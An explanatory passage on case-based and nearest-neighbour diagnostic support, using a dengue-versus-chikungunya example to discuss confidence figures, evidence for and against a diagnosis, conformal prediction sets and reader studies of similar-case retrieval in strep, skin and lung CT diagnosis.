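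When Schoonderwoerd and colleagues designed their certainty display, they also found that people may take 50% for a random guess, or assume that a figure below 50% means another diagnosis is more likely. With ten neighbours and votes of 4, 2, 2 and 2, the leading disease has only 40% but twice as many votes as any other. The team replaced the percentage with five levels of certainty in words. A prediction set avoids the single figure by listing every disease that the program can't rule out at a chosen error rate.

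Another measure uses the distances:

$$R = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest case with another diagnosis}}{\text{distance to the nearest case with the suggested diagnosis}}$$

This is a simplified version of a trust score that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018. A value above 1 means that the nearest case with the suggested diagnosis is closer than any case with a different one. The ratio depends on only two stored cases, so one wrong label can change it completely. The ratio is also the same for distances of 40 and 20 as for distances of 2 and 1, although a patient whose nearest case is at distance 20 may resemble nobody in the case base. A display should therefore include both distances.

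The next table shows both measures for the three versions of the patient's record. In the middle column, the program includes all tied cases in the vote.

| | Platelets stored as absent | Platelets left out | Platelets entered as low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | chikungunya | chikungunya | dengue |
| Vote share | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Nearest case with another diagnosis | 2 | 1 | 1 |
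| Nearest case with the suggested diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio | 2 to 0 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |

On the first day, before anyone had measured the platelets, both figures were at their maximum because the vote was unanimous and the ratio, 2 to 0, was infinite. Once the laboratory result was in, the vote share fell to 67% and the ratio to 1 to 1, which favours neither disease. Confidence fell even though the information had improved, so a physician who compared the two screens and trusted the figures would prefer the suggestion made without the platelet result.

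A better formula cannot solve this problem, because a patient with a normal platelet count and a patient whose platelets nobody measured both have the record 11101. Any figure the program calculates from the record and the case base must be the same for both, whether it is a vote share, a distance ratio or a neural network's probability.

Even a program with a separate code for "not measured" can produce a misleading figure. When it leaves platelets out, the vote share falls to 60%, but the ratio is still infinite because C3 matches on the other four findings. Changing only the tie rule can move the ratio to the other extreme. If the program breaks ties at random and picks both dengue cases, it suggests dengue with a ratio of 0 to 1, the lowest possible value.

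Showing what information would make the system more certain, as the paediatricians requested, addresses this problem more directly. For the first-day record, that information is the platelet count. The system should name the missing test next to the confidence figure, so that a physician who sees 100% also sees which test to order.

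## What happens when diseases share symptoms

Sometimes the choice between dengue and chikungunya is still close after the missing test result arrives. With the low platelet count entered, D1, D3 and C3 each match the patient on four of the five findings. D1 and C3 are also the most typical dengue and chikungunya cases, meaning each is the closest on average to the other cases of its disease, so the patient is equally close to the most typical case of either.

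Such ties happen because a finding that both diseases produce adds nothing to the distance from either, so only the few findings that differ can separate them. In the example, only low platelets and severe joint pain differ much between the two groups. This patient has both, and each suggests a different disease. Changing the feature weights can break the tie, but only because someone has decided in advance which finding should count more.

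A list of matches hides the conflict. The screen would show fever, rash, severe joint pain and low platelets beside D3, and these seem to be four reasons to suspect dengue. It would show fever, rash, severe joint pain and pain behind the eyes beside C3, and these seem to be four reasons to suspect chikungunya. Three of the four findings are on both lists, but the same finding can't favour dengue over chikungunya and also chikungunya over dengue.

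### Matches that count against the diagnosis

McSherry (2004) argued in *Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR* that a past case can be a misleading explanation because it doesn't separate the features that support the predicted outcome from those that oppose it. If a finding that the patient shares with a dengue case is more common in another disease, the match is evidence against dengue.

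D3 shows how this happens. The table lists how many stored cases of each disease had each finding. The evidence ratio compares the proportions of the two diseases' cases that had the finding, and a value below 1 means the finding favours chikungunya.

| Finding | Dengue cases | Chikungunya cases | Evidence ratio | Does D3 match the patient? | Evidence on dengue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.33 | yes | for |
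| Rash | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | yes | against |
| Severe joint pain | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | yes | against |
| Low platelets | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4.00 | yes | for |
| Pain behind the eyes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | no | neither |

Two of the four matches count against dengue, and the one mismatch makes no difference. The ratios come from a common formula:

$$\text{ratio}(f) = \frac{(a_f + 1)/(n_a + 2)}{(b_f + 1)/(n_b + 2)}$$

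Here $a_f$ of the $n_a$ dengue cases and $b_f$ of the $n_b$ chikungunya cases had finding $f$. The extra 1 and 2 prevent division by zero for low platelets, which no chikungunya case had.

McSherry's remedy is to find which features support the outcome and which oppose it, and to build the explanation from both. For D3, the screen could read "For dengue: low platelets, fever. Against dengue: severe joint pain, rash." If the two diseases are equally common and the findings occur independently within each disease, the program can also multiply the ratios to get the odds, which are 2 to 1 for dengue. Without the platelet result, they are 2 to 1 for chikungunya. The physician can see that the suggestion depends on one blood test, which was not clear from the list of four matches.

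This is compatible with the a fortiori argument, in which D3 was good evidence for dengue because that patient had severe joint pain and still had dengue. D3 shows that severe joint pain doesn't exclude dengue, but a physician who counts matches will wrongly treat joint pain as a sign of dengue.

The labels are only as reliable as the counts they are based on. Rash counts against dengue here because a single patient, D2, didn't have a rash. With six cases, the display should show the counts as well as the label, so that the physician can ignore a difference of one patient.

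Measured quantities also need a cut-off, and McSherry chose it by comparing the weight of evidence from values above and below each candidate. Suppose the three dengue patients had platelet counts of 70,000, 95,000 and 140,000 per microlitre, and the chikungunya patients had 155,000, 210,000 and 260,000. With a cut-off of 100,000, a low count has a ratio of 3 and a higher count has a ratio of 0.5. A cut-off of 150,000 separates the diseases better in both directions, with ratios of 4 and 0.25. However, a count of 149,000 is then strong evidence for dengue and a count of 151,000 is strong evidence against it, although repeating the test could easily put either patient on the other side of the cut-off. Showing the measured count beside the label would warn the physician that the result is this close to the cut-off.

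### How often the symptoms fit several diseases

The symptoms of real patients with these infections overlap at least as much as those of the invented ones. Mejía, Shu and Ji (2023), in *Accuracy of Dengue, Chikungunya, and Zika diagnoses by primary healthcare physicians*, studied 415 patients at six clinics in Honduras in 2016 and 2017. Physicians had diagnosed each patient with dengue, chikungunya or Zika, a third virus that the same mosquitoes carry. The symptoms of 45.5% fitted more than one of the health ministry's case definitions, which are checklists for classifying such infections. Only one of the 48 patients diagnosed with Zika fitted the Zika definition alone, and none of the 51 diagnosed with chikungunya fitted the chikungunya definition alone.

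The researchers then tested dried blood from each patient for the genetic material of all three viruses. They also tested 248 patients whose physicians had blamed the fever on something else.

| Physician's diagnosis | Patients | Dengue found | Chikungunya found | Zika found | Dengue and Zika found | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 316 | 26 | 4 | 59 | 4 | 223 |
| Chikungunya | 51 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
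| Zika | 48 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Another viral illness | 248 | 31 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 196 |

Mejía and colleagues put the physicians' accuracy at 30.84%, but this is the share of the 415 patients who tested positive for any of the three viruses. The test found the virus that the physician had named in only 43 of the 415, or about 10%. Some of the negative results may be infections that the test missed, but missed infections can't explain the 59 patients who were diagnosed with dengue and tested positive for Zika. These patients outnumber those whose dengue diagnosis the test confirmed.

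A nearest-neighbour program would repeat these mistakes if its case base stored the physicians' diagnoses. All 51 of its chikungunya cases would be patients who tested negative for it. Its suggestions could agree with local physicians most of the time and still be wrong about as often as the physicians are. Showing the neighbours wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would have the expected symptoms and label.

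Weights learned from records of physicians' diagnoses would mostly capture how physicians make the diagnosis. Mejía and colleagues found that patients diagnosed with dengue had about three times the odds of each of three textbook signs (pain behind the eyes, joint pain and red eyes) compared with patients who had other fevers. When they repeated the analysis with confirmed infections, none of these signs distinguished dengue from other fevers. They had too few confirmed chikungunya infections to learn anything about that disease.

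When more than two diseases are possible, a label such as "against dengue" has to name the alternative. In the same figures, joint pain raised the odds of a dengue diagnosis by a factor of 2.84 and the odds of a chikungunya diagnosis by a factor of 27.44, both compared with other fevers. At least in these physicians' judgement, joint pain therefore supports dengue over an ordinary viral fever but counts against dengue when the alternative is chikungunya. The screen could show this as "Severe joint pain: favours chikungunya over dengue."

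Even the platelet count separated these patients less sharply than in the invented example. Patients with confirmed infections tended to have lower counts, but not low enough to count as low by the usual definition. The researchers suggest that people often visit a primary care clinic before the typical signs develop. A program that stores platelets only as low or not low would lose this difference. A normal result on the second day of illness is also weaker evidence against dengue than one on the fifth, so the program should record when the patient fell ill.

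### Two classifiers from 2026

More data would help if a shortage of cases were the main problem. *AI-Assisted Differentiation of Dengue and Chikungunya Using Big, Imbalanced Epidemiological Data* (2026) describes models trained on Brazilian records from 2013 to 2020 of about 4.3 million dengue cases, 325,000 chikungunya cases and 2.1 million "discarded" cases, in which the diagnosis was inconclusive. The models don't use laboratory results because they were intended for clinics without a laboratory.

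Their random forest had an AUROC, averaged over the three groups, of 0.9865 on the validation data but only 0.8329 on the held-out test records. The abstract gives only the higher figure. The two sets had a similar mix of years, regions and diagnoses, so a drop this large is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it. The forest classified discarded cases about equally well in both sets, so the drop came from dengue and chikungunya, the two diseases that physicians most need the tool to separate.

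A neural network performed about equally well on the two sets and found 99.86% of the chikungunya cases. But its balanced accuracy for chikungunya, the average of its accuracy on patients with the disease and on patients without it, was 0.9283, so it must also have labelled about 14% of the other patients as having chikungunya. Since fewer than 5% of the records were chikungunya, only about a quarter of the patients it labelled this way would have the disease. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to test, but not for making a diagnosis.

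The forest relied on features including the week when symptoms began, the city of infection and the patient's health region. This is reasonable, since a physician also wants to know which virus is spreading locally. But if a program used the same features to find neighbours, some patients would match mainly because they fell ill in the same town in the same month. The display would have to separate "similar symptoms" from "same outbreak", since outbreak matches lose their value when a different virus arrives.

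Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, tested a language model that scores a fixed list of 24 conditions without writing any text. The data were 1,200 symptom descriptions of unknown origin, averaging about 31 words. After training on 960 of them, the model got 229 of the other 240 right. Six of the 11 errors involved dengue. The model mistook two dengue cases for chicken pox and typhoid, and labelled four cases of other conditions as dengue.

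Ahmed attributes most of the errors to shared symptoms, such as fever and headache in typhoid and dengue. No clinician reviewed this interpretation, and a language model helped draft the notes on which symptoms overlap. Some errors don't fit this explanation, such as high blood pressure classified as a drug reaction. Two simple models that counted words and word pairs made only three errors on the same 240 cases, so most of the language model's mistakes can't have come from symptoms that are impossible to tell apart.

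In another experiment, more relevant to overlapping symptoms, Ahmed wrote a description of psoriasis, a skin disease, with an itchy red rash, cracked and bleeding skin, and silvery scales. The model gave psoriasis a probability above 99.99%. When he deleted the silvery scales, it switched to impetigo, a bacterial skin infection, with a probability of 99.59%. As Ahmed points out, an itchy, cracked, bleeding rash could have many causes. The model was still almost certain, even though it had lost the finding that separated the candidates. He tried the procedure on only four descriptions, all his own, so it isn't clear how common this is.

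Neither paper tested explanations. The Brazilian models came with no explanations for individual patients, and no physician used Ahmed's deletions to judge a suggestion. A study from Germany examined what physicians think of explanations for diseases that look alike.

### How physicians argue for one diagnosis over another

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) concerns patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The three main causes are epileptic seizures, fainting, and psychogenic seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but have psychological causes. The episode is usually over by the time a physician sees the patient, and no single symptom identifies the cause, so physicians combine weak evidence for one cause with reasons to exclude the others.

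The model was a Bayesian network, which links risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms by probabilities. It does not use neighbours, so the results apply to k-NN only insofar as a k-NN system could offer the same kinds of argument. The researchers built the network from 32 hospital letters and an earlier set of reports on 300 patients, using 36 features. They filled in sentence templates to produce three types of explanation. The table gives shortened versions for a patient diagnosed with fainting.

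| Type | Argument |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The episodes happen only while standing or walking, and lying down can help, so fainting is very likely. |
| Counterfactual | With clear triggers and a fluctuating course, a psychogenic seizure would be most likely. With epileptic activity in the brain recording and episodes that didn't start only from standing or walking, an epileptic seizure would be. |
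| Exclusion | There are no clear triggers and no epileptic activity in the brain recording, so an epileptic seizure is unlikely. There are no known psychiatric conditions and no uncoordinated movements, so a psychogenic seizure is unlikely. |

Eight physicians from two epilepsy departments read ten real cases: four of epilepsy, three of fainting and three of psychogenic seizures. For each case they gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then saw the three explanations one after another. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how comprehensible, plausible and complete it was, and on whether they would use something similar to explain the case to a colleague.

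Physicians rated attribution highest overall, and its lead was clearest in plausibility. They found all three types of explanation at least moderately comprehensible. The counterfactuals and exclusions scored lower than attribution for completeness, even though they covered the alternative diagnoses and attribution didn't. Most physicians gave all three types low ratings for use with a colleague.

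In their own explanations, the physicians most often called the case typical of the disease. The second most common pattern was to exclude other diagnoses, and the third was to list symptoms. Many explanations combined these, for example by describing a typical seizure and adding that nothing suggested another cause. Although the physicians often argued by exclusion themselves, they gave low ratings to the exclusions that the program generated.

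In interviews, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They disliked seeing the same types of argument for every patient and expected a difficult case to get a different explanation from an obvious one. Some wanted more detail, such as statistics on similar patients, while others worried about having too much to read.

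The reasons given for excluding diagnoses may also have been a problem. Epileptic seizures often have no obvious trigger, so the absence of triggers is a poor reason to exclude epilepsy and could even count in its favour. The template presents a feature as evidence regardless of which diagnosis it favours, which is McSherry's problem again. One of the physicians also cited triggers as a reason to diagnose fainting in this patient, but according to the program's explanation there were none. Liedeker and colleagues don't report ratings for individual explanations, so it is impossible to tell how much such flaws lowered the scores.

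Attribution had an advantage unrelated to its form. If the two features that most influenced the model were not among those medical experts considered relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential features that were. This makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model. If the model had relied on something irrelevant, the explanation would still have sounded sensible, so physicians could not have used it to notice the problem.

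Most of the study's cases were also easy for the physicians, who all diagnosed eight of the ten correctly before seeing any explanation. In the other two, they were much less certain, and two participants gave no answer. Explanations could have mattered most in those two cases, but the paper doesn't report separate ratings for them. The study measured whether the physicians liked the explanations, but they didn't diagnose the patients again afterwards, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

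A nearest-neighbour program could produce both of the arguments that these physicians used most. For typicality, it could compare the patient with the central case of each disease. In the example, this would give a useful warning, because the patient is equally close to the typical dengue case and the typical chikungunya case. For exclusion, it could report that none of the stored chikungunya patients had low platelets. But there are only three such patients, and even if 63% of all chikungunya patients had low platelets, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the three did. The explanation should therefore include the count, "none of three", which few physicians would accept as grounds for excluding a disease.

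### Suggesting a set of diagnoses

If the evidence can't exclude chikungunya, the program can leave it on the list. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed a method called conformal prediction that decides which diagnoses to keep, given an error rate that the designers choose. It tries out each disease in turn:

1. Add the new patient to the case base with that disease as the diagnosis.
2. Calculate how strange every case is, including the new patient.
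3. Find the proportion of cases that are at least as strange as the new patient. This is the p-value for the disease.
4. Keep the disease if its p-value is above the error rate.

The formula for the p-value of disease $y$ is

$$p(y) = \frac{\text{number of cases with } \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of stored cases, $\alpha_i$ is the strangeness of case $i$ and $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ is that of the new patient. The count includes the new patient, so the p-value is never zero. A high p-value means that the patient would not be unusual among the stored cases if the diagnosis were $y$. It is not the probability of the disease, and the p-values for different diseases don't have to add up to 1.

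Designers can choose how to measure strangeness. One option is to invert the earlier confidence ratio, dividing the distance to the nearest case with the same diagnosis by the distance to the nearest case with a different one. The table gives the results for the patient with the low platelet count.

| Case | Strangeness if the patient has dengue | Strangeness if the patient has chikungunya |
|---|---|---|
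| New patient | 1 | 1 |
| D1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| D3 | 1 | 2 |
| C1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| C3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cases at least as strange as the patient | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| p-value | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two p-values are identical, although the vote was 2 to 1 for dengue. At an error rate of 20%, the program would suggest "dengue or chikungunya".

With an error rate of 10%, the set will contain the correct disease for at least 90% of patients, provided new patients come from the same population as the stored ones. Under that condition, a new patient's strangeness under the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it will be among the strangest 10% no more than 10% of the time. This guarantee holds for any measure of strangeness, but a poor measure will produce long lists.

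The 90% is an average over all patients, so a program can reach it while missing every case of an uncommon disease. Chikungunya made up less than 5% of the Brazilian records, so a program could leave it out of every set and still include the correct answer for 95% of patients. Designers can prevent this by comparing the patient only with stored cases of the disease under consideration, so that the guarantee holds for each disease separately.

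With $n$ cases of a disease, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the program needs at least nine cases to exclude that disease at a 10% error rate and 19 at a 5% error rate. With only three cases of each disease in the invented case base, it could not exclude either one. In a system for rare diseases, every set would include hundreds of diseases with a few cases each, so the designers would have to accept a weaker guarantee or group related diseases together.

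The guarantee also depends on the stored cases being representative, so it doesn't cover a new virus or a disease missing from the case base. If measles is missing, a measles patient may differ so much from the stored cases of every disease that the set is empty. The screen should present this result as "unlike the stored cases" instead of as an error. But a measles patient who resembles the dengue cases will get a set containing only dengue, which will look like a confident suggestion.

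Neither the p-values nor the other confidence figures show that a platelet result is missing. The first-day record has a p-value of 1 for chikungunya and 0.29 for dengue, so the program would drop dengue at an error rate of 30%.

Despite these limits, a set of two diagnoses has advantages over a single answer. The German physicians wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was and expected difficult cases to look different from easy ones, and the length of the set shows both. Listing more diagnoses also makes it more likely that the correct one is included. Ahmed's model ranked the correct condition first for 229 of the 240 descriptions and in its top three for 238. But a fixed list of three gives the physician two wrong diagnoses even when the case is obvious, whereas a conformal set can shrink to one.

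Showing both diseases can also change treatment before the diagnosis is known. Physicians generally avoid aspirin and ibuprofen while dengue is possible, because these drugs can make bleeding worse. If the program suggested only chikungunya, a physician might prescribe ibuprofen for the joint pain. A physician who sees "dengue or chikungunya" can choose paracetamol, which is safer, until a test excludes dengue.

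The set is most useful if the program also names that test. It can't learn which one from the five findings, because the platelet result is already in and nothing else in the stored records separates the two diseases. Someone has to add the medical knowledge for each pair of diseases that the program often confuses. For dengue, the right test depends on how long the patient has been ill. According to the paper on the Brazilian models, a test for a dengue virus protein may be preferable in the first five days, and an antibody test after that. The Brazilian data didn't record how many days had passed since symptoms began, so a program built on them could list the two diseases but would need that number from the physician before suggesting a test. Antibody tests can also fail to distinguish dengue from Zika, as Mejía and colleagues note, so where Zika is spreading the program should add it to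 the diseases to test for.

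## Whether showing similar cases improves physicians' diagnoses

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose the same kind of cases with and without an aid, and researchers count the correct answers to measure whether the aid improves diagnoses. Researchers rarely test explanations on clinicians, in reader studies or otherwise. For *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) searched leading journals and conferences for papers published after 2017 that tested explanations on clinicians with a usable decision support system, and found 17.

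The reader studies that showed similar cases cover sore throats, skin lesions and lung scans. Their results range from no improvement to nearly three times as many correct diagnoses.

### Example cases beside correct advice

Clinicians who see patients by video often have to judge a sore throat without a test for strep, a bacterial infection that may need antibiotics. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave eight real cases to 121 of these clinicians in the United States: 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners. Each case consisted of the patient's age, sex and symptoms, along with a photograph of the throat.

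For the first four cases, participants saw the Modified Centor score, a standard rule that estimates the likelihood of strep from age and four signs and symptoms. For the other four, they saw an AI prediction of "positive" or "negative". The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of support for that prediction:

- performance figures, which compared the AI's accuracy with that of a rapid strep test
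- feature contributions, a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue pushed the prediction each way
- examples, consisting of two similar throats with the same diagnosis and two throats with the opposite one

In the table, sensitivity is the share of strep patients whom participants identified, and specificity is the share of patients without strep whom they correctly called negative.

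| | Centor score | Performance figures | Feature contributions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Patients without strep referred for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The three kinds of support made almost no difference to how many strep patients the participants found, but false alarms differed. Participants shown feature contributions wrongly diagnosed strep in about 27 of 78 judgements, compared with about 9 of 86 for those shown examples. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between examples and performance figures could be. No group saw the prediction alone, so the study can't show that any kind of support was better than the prediction alone.

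Much of the increase in sensitivity from 0.10 to about 0.6 with the AI may come from how the advice was worded. For patients with strep, the Centor display showed a likelihood of only 11% to 17%, which makes "negative" a sensible answer, while the AI display showed "positive" outright. The two sensitivities also come from different sets of four patients.

Gomez and colleagues built a mock-up instead of a working model, and its predictions were always correct. Participants' rate of agreement with it was therefore also their accuracy, and because half the patients had strep, the agreement row is the average of the two rows above it. The study did not test how participants would respond to wrong advice. If those shown examples had accepted wrong advice as often as they accepted correct advice, they would have got only 24% of such cases right, the worst result of the three groups. They might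 instead have had the best result if the examples had made them suspicious of the advice.

The researchers also chose the examples by hand, picking two similar throats by eye for each case and using the same pair of opposite throats for every case with the same prediction. A program searching thousands of smartphone photographs would sometimes match two of them because of the lighting. With only four cases per condition, each participant saw just two patients without strep, so one false positive halved that person's specificity.

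Fewer false positives did not lead to fewer tests. Participants who saw examples diagnosed strep in 10% of the patients who didn't have it but referred 40% of those patients for a test, so they must have sent at least 30% for testing despite judging them negative. This is a reasonable precaution, but a telehealth service that hoped to save patients a trip would gain little from the higher specificity.

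### Similar images or probabilities

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared similar images with two other forms of support, this time using a real neural network. The trade publication HealthExec reported that 302 people from 41 countries took part, 169 of them dermatologists. They diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions first on their own and then with one of three aids: the network's probability for each possible diagnosis, its probability that the lesion was malignant, or images of similar lesions with known diagnoses.

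*Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, the researchers' own account of the study, reports that only the list of probabilities improved physicians' accuracy. Early in the study, people working with the network were more accurate than the network alone, so they must have corrected some of its wrong advice.

One possible reason for this result is that the list of probabilities fit the participants' task, which was to choose among several diagnoses. The failure of the malignancy figure suggests this, since a single number for "malignant" can't distinguish one type of malignant lesion from another. With similar images, participants had to judge how good each match was and then combine the diagnoses themselves. In a nearest-neighbour system, the program does this when it counts the votes.

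The two results are compatible because Gomez and colleagues showed participants a prediction alongside the examples, whereas Tschandl and colleagues offered the images in place of the probabilities. Examples may help people assess an answer they already have but do little to help them find one.

### Searching for similar lung scans

The more than 200 interstitial lung diseases inflame or scar lung tissue, and many look alike on a CT scan. A hazy area called ground-glass opacity, for instance, occurs in many of them. In most of the systems tested for these diseases, the radiologist outlines a suspicious area on the scan, a neural network turns that area into an embedding, and the program finds the stored areas with the closest embeddings. Radiologists call this content-based image retrieval. It is a nearest-neighbour search without the final vote on a diagnosis.

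Three teams tested different versions of Similar Patient Search, a commercial product from Siemens Healthineers: Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*; Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*; and Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*. In Vienna, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) used a prototype from the company contextflow for *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs*. In South Korea, Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, tested a system that compares the extent and distribution of disease patterns and needs no outline.

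| Study | Readers | Scans | What counted as correct | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 medical students | 50 | any of up to three diagnoses | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 50 | any of up to three diagnoses | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Choe and colleagues | 8, of varying experience | 80 | most probable diagnosis | 46.1% | 60.9% |
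| Röhrich and colleagues | 4 residents, 4 senior radiologists | 108 | suspected diagnosis | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 50 | any of up to three diagnoses | 18.4% | 33.6% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 14 | first diagnosis | 35.7% | 46.4% |

Every row shows an improvement, ranging from 2 to 55 percentage points. The gains with the same Siemens product range from 11 to 55 points, so software quality can't fully explain the variation.

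### What readers could consult without the software

Clicking a disease in the Similar Patient Search results opens a built-in textbook entry with its definition, typical imaging signs, alternative diagnoses and common pitfalls. In the two studies with the largest gains for this product, readers had nothing to consult in the first round, so the studies compared a search engine and textbook with no help at all. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the software helps residents more than a few well-written books would.

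Böttcher and colleagues let their two residents use books and the internet in every session. The residents got 10 of 28 readings right without the software and 13 of 28 with it. One went from 5 correct to 8, and the other had 5 both times. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 330 independent readings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

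The abstract of that paper reports a larger rise, from 35.7% to 53.6%, and concludes that the software improves accuracy. However, the 53.6% comes from a different set of 14 patients, for whom using the software was optional. The rise in confident diagnoses, from 32.2% to 50.0%, has the same flaw. For the patients whom the residents diagnosed under both conditions, 9 of 28 diagnoses were confident each time.

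The studies also differed in how they chose patients and what readers knew about them. Pogarell and colleagues took their 50 cases from diseases that the software covers and picked representative scans by hand. Their study therefore didn't test patients whose disease is missing from the database, the one situation in which a search for neighbours is bound to fail. Their readers also knew each patient's main symptoms and whether the patient smoked, and could filter the results by features such as "chronic" or "infectious". Haubold and colleagues' residents knew only age and sex. Readers can use clinical information to rule out a scan that looks similar but comes from a different kind of patient.

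In four of the five studies, readers saw the same scans twice, first without the software and then with it. They received no feedback in between, at least in the Siemens studies, but they could still have learned something or looked harder the second time. Haubold and colleagues did the most to check this. A year later, three of their residents read the scans again without the software and scored no higher than they had with it. They then reread the scans with the software on the same day, and their scores rose again. This is evidence against lasting practice as the explanation for the gain, although a second look at a scan on the same day might help by itself.

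Three of the studies also have commercial ties. Pogarell and colleagues' paper lists Siemens among its affiliations, Haubold and colleagues' paper lists both Siemens and the publisher of the built-in textbook, and Röhrich and colleagues' paper lists contextflow.

### How both groups can improve while the total barely changes

Röhrich and colleagues ran the study closest to hospital routine. Their eight radiologists worked at a clinical workstation, and none read the same scan twice. They could use any source they liked in both phases and decided whether to open the software.

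The abstract gives an "overall" accuracy of 34.7% without the software and 42.2% with it. These figures cover only the readings in which a radiologist looked something up, and the complete results are less impressive.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 33 of 95 (34.7%) | 65 of 154 (42.2%) |
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 64 of 121 (52.9%) | 35 of 60 (58.3%) |
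| All readings | 97 of 216 (44.9%) | 100 of 214 (46.7%) |

Accuracy rose by 7.5 points in the first group and by 5.4 in the second, but by only 1.8 overall. This is possible because many readings moved from one group to the other. Suppose the software changed no diagnoses but was so convenient that radiologists began to look up cases of medium difficulty. Those cases are harder than the other cases read without a look-up, so accuracy in that group rises when they leave. They are also easier than the cases that radiologists had always looked up, so accuracy rises in the group they join.

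The software may still have had an effect, but this makes the last row the only fair comparison. In that row, the software added about three correct diagnoses in more than 200 readings.

### Time per scan

Röhrich and colleagues' main finding is that reading time fell by an estimated 31.3%, after adjusting for the reader and for look-ups. Radiologists saved 110 seconds when they looked something up, which makes sense if an image search is faster than typing words into a website. But they also saved 39 seconds on scans for which they looked nothing up, which faster searching can't explain. They always used the software in the second phase, 9 to 15 months after the first, so familiarity with the procedure probably accounts for part of the reduction.

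The residents in Haubold and colleagues' study took longer with the software, averaging 251 seconds per scan instead of 205. Over 50 scans, the average resident spent 38 more minutes and made 7.6 more correct diagnoses, or five extra minutes per additional correct diagnosis. The extra time fell to 13 seconds per scan in the second half of the cases. It also varied widely between residents. One resident's average rose from 131 seconds to 325, with only one additional correct diagnosis, while another was slightly faster with the software and got 14 more scans right.

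Total time hardly changed for Böttcher and colleagues' residents, but the median time they spent looking at the patient's own scan fell from 104 seconds to 54, while the time they spent on research rose from 31 to 81. The residents had seen the same scans six weeks earlier, so they may have needed less time to examine them. But if the effect is real, it is worrying, because a radiologist who turns to the neighbours sooner has less chance to notice a detail that none of them share.

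Pogarell and colleagues did not measure time.

### When the closest scan has a different disease

Similar cases can help only if the program finds useful ones, and scans that look alike don't always share a diagnosis. In *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, Oosawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether their program's matches looked alike and whether they shared a diagnosis. An engineer compared each of 70 scans with the five that the program ranked closest to it, and rated their visual similarity 4.37 out of 5 on average. The team chose an engineer because the disease a physician suspected might influence how similar two scans seemed.

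In a second test, the team checked whether the five neighbours belonged to the same broad category as the patient. When the patient had an interstitial lung disease, 94% of the neighbours had one too. When the patient had some other lung condition, only 64% of the neighbours were in the same category. The study didn't test readers, so it doesn't show how many the mismatched scans would have misled.

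Experts also disagree about what a good match is. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (2024), two radiologists rated scans retrieved for patients with obstructive lung disease. One considered 53.2% of the scans similar to the patient's, and the other 76.4%. The first radiologist found 74% of the top-ranked scans similar but only 48% of those ranked third.

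The neighbours that the Siemens product returns depend on where the reader draws the outline. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, two residents and an expert outlined different parts of the same lungs, and the residents also marked different numbers of areas. The first result shared at least one visible pattern with the outlined area in 45 of 61 searches. The researchers suggest that marking more areas improves the results, since the resident who marked about two per patient had a match rate of 77.7%, against 70.1% for the one who usually marked a single area. But any shared pattern counted as a match, and two areas usually contain more patterns than one, so the rate would tend to rise even if the software returned the same scans.

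Outlining also lets a radiologist's first impression influence which cases the program returns. A radiologist who suspects a certain disease will probably mark the area that looks most like it, and the program will return patients with that appearance. The product's database has no healthy lungs, so every search returns patients with a disease. The residents recognised all the healthy patients on their own, but if they had mistaken one for a diseased patient, the software could not have corrected them.

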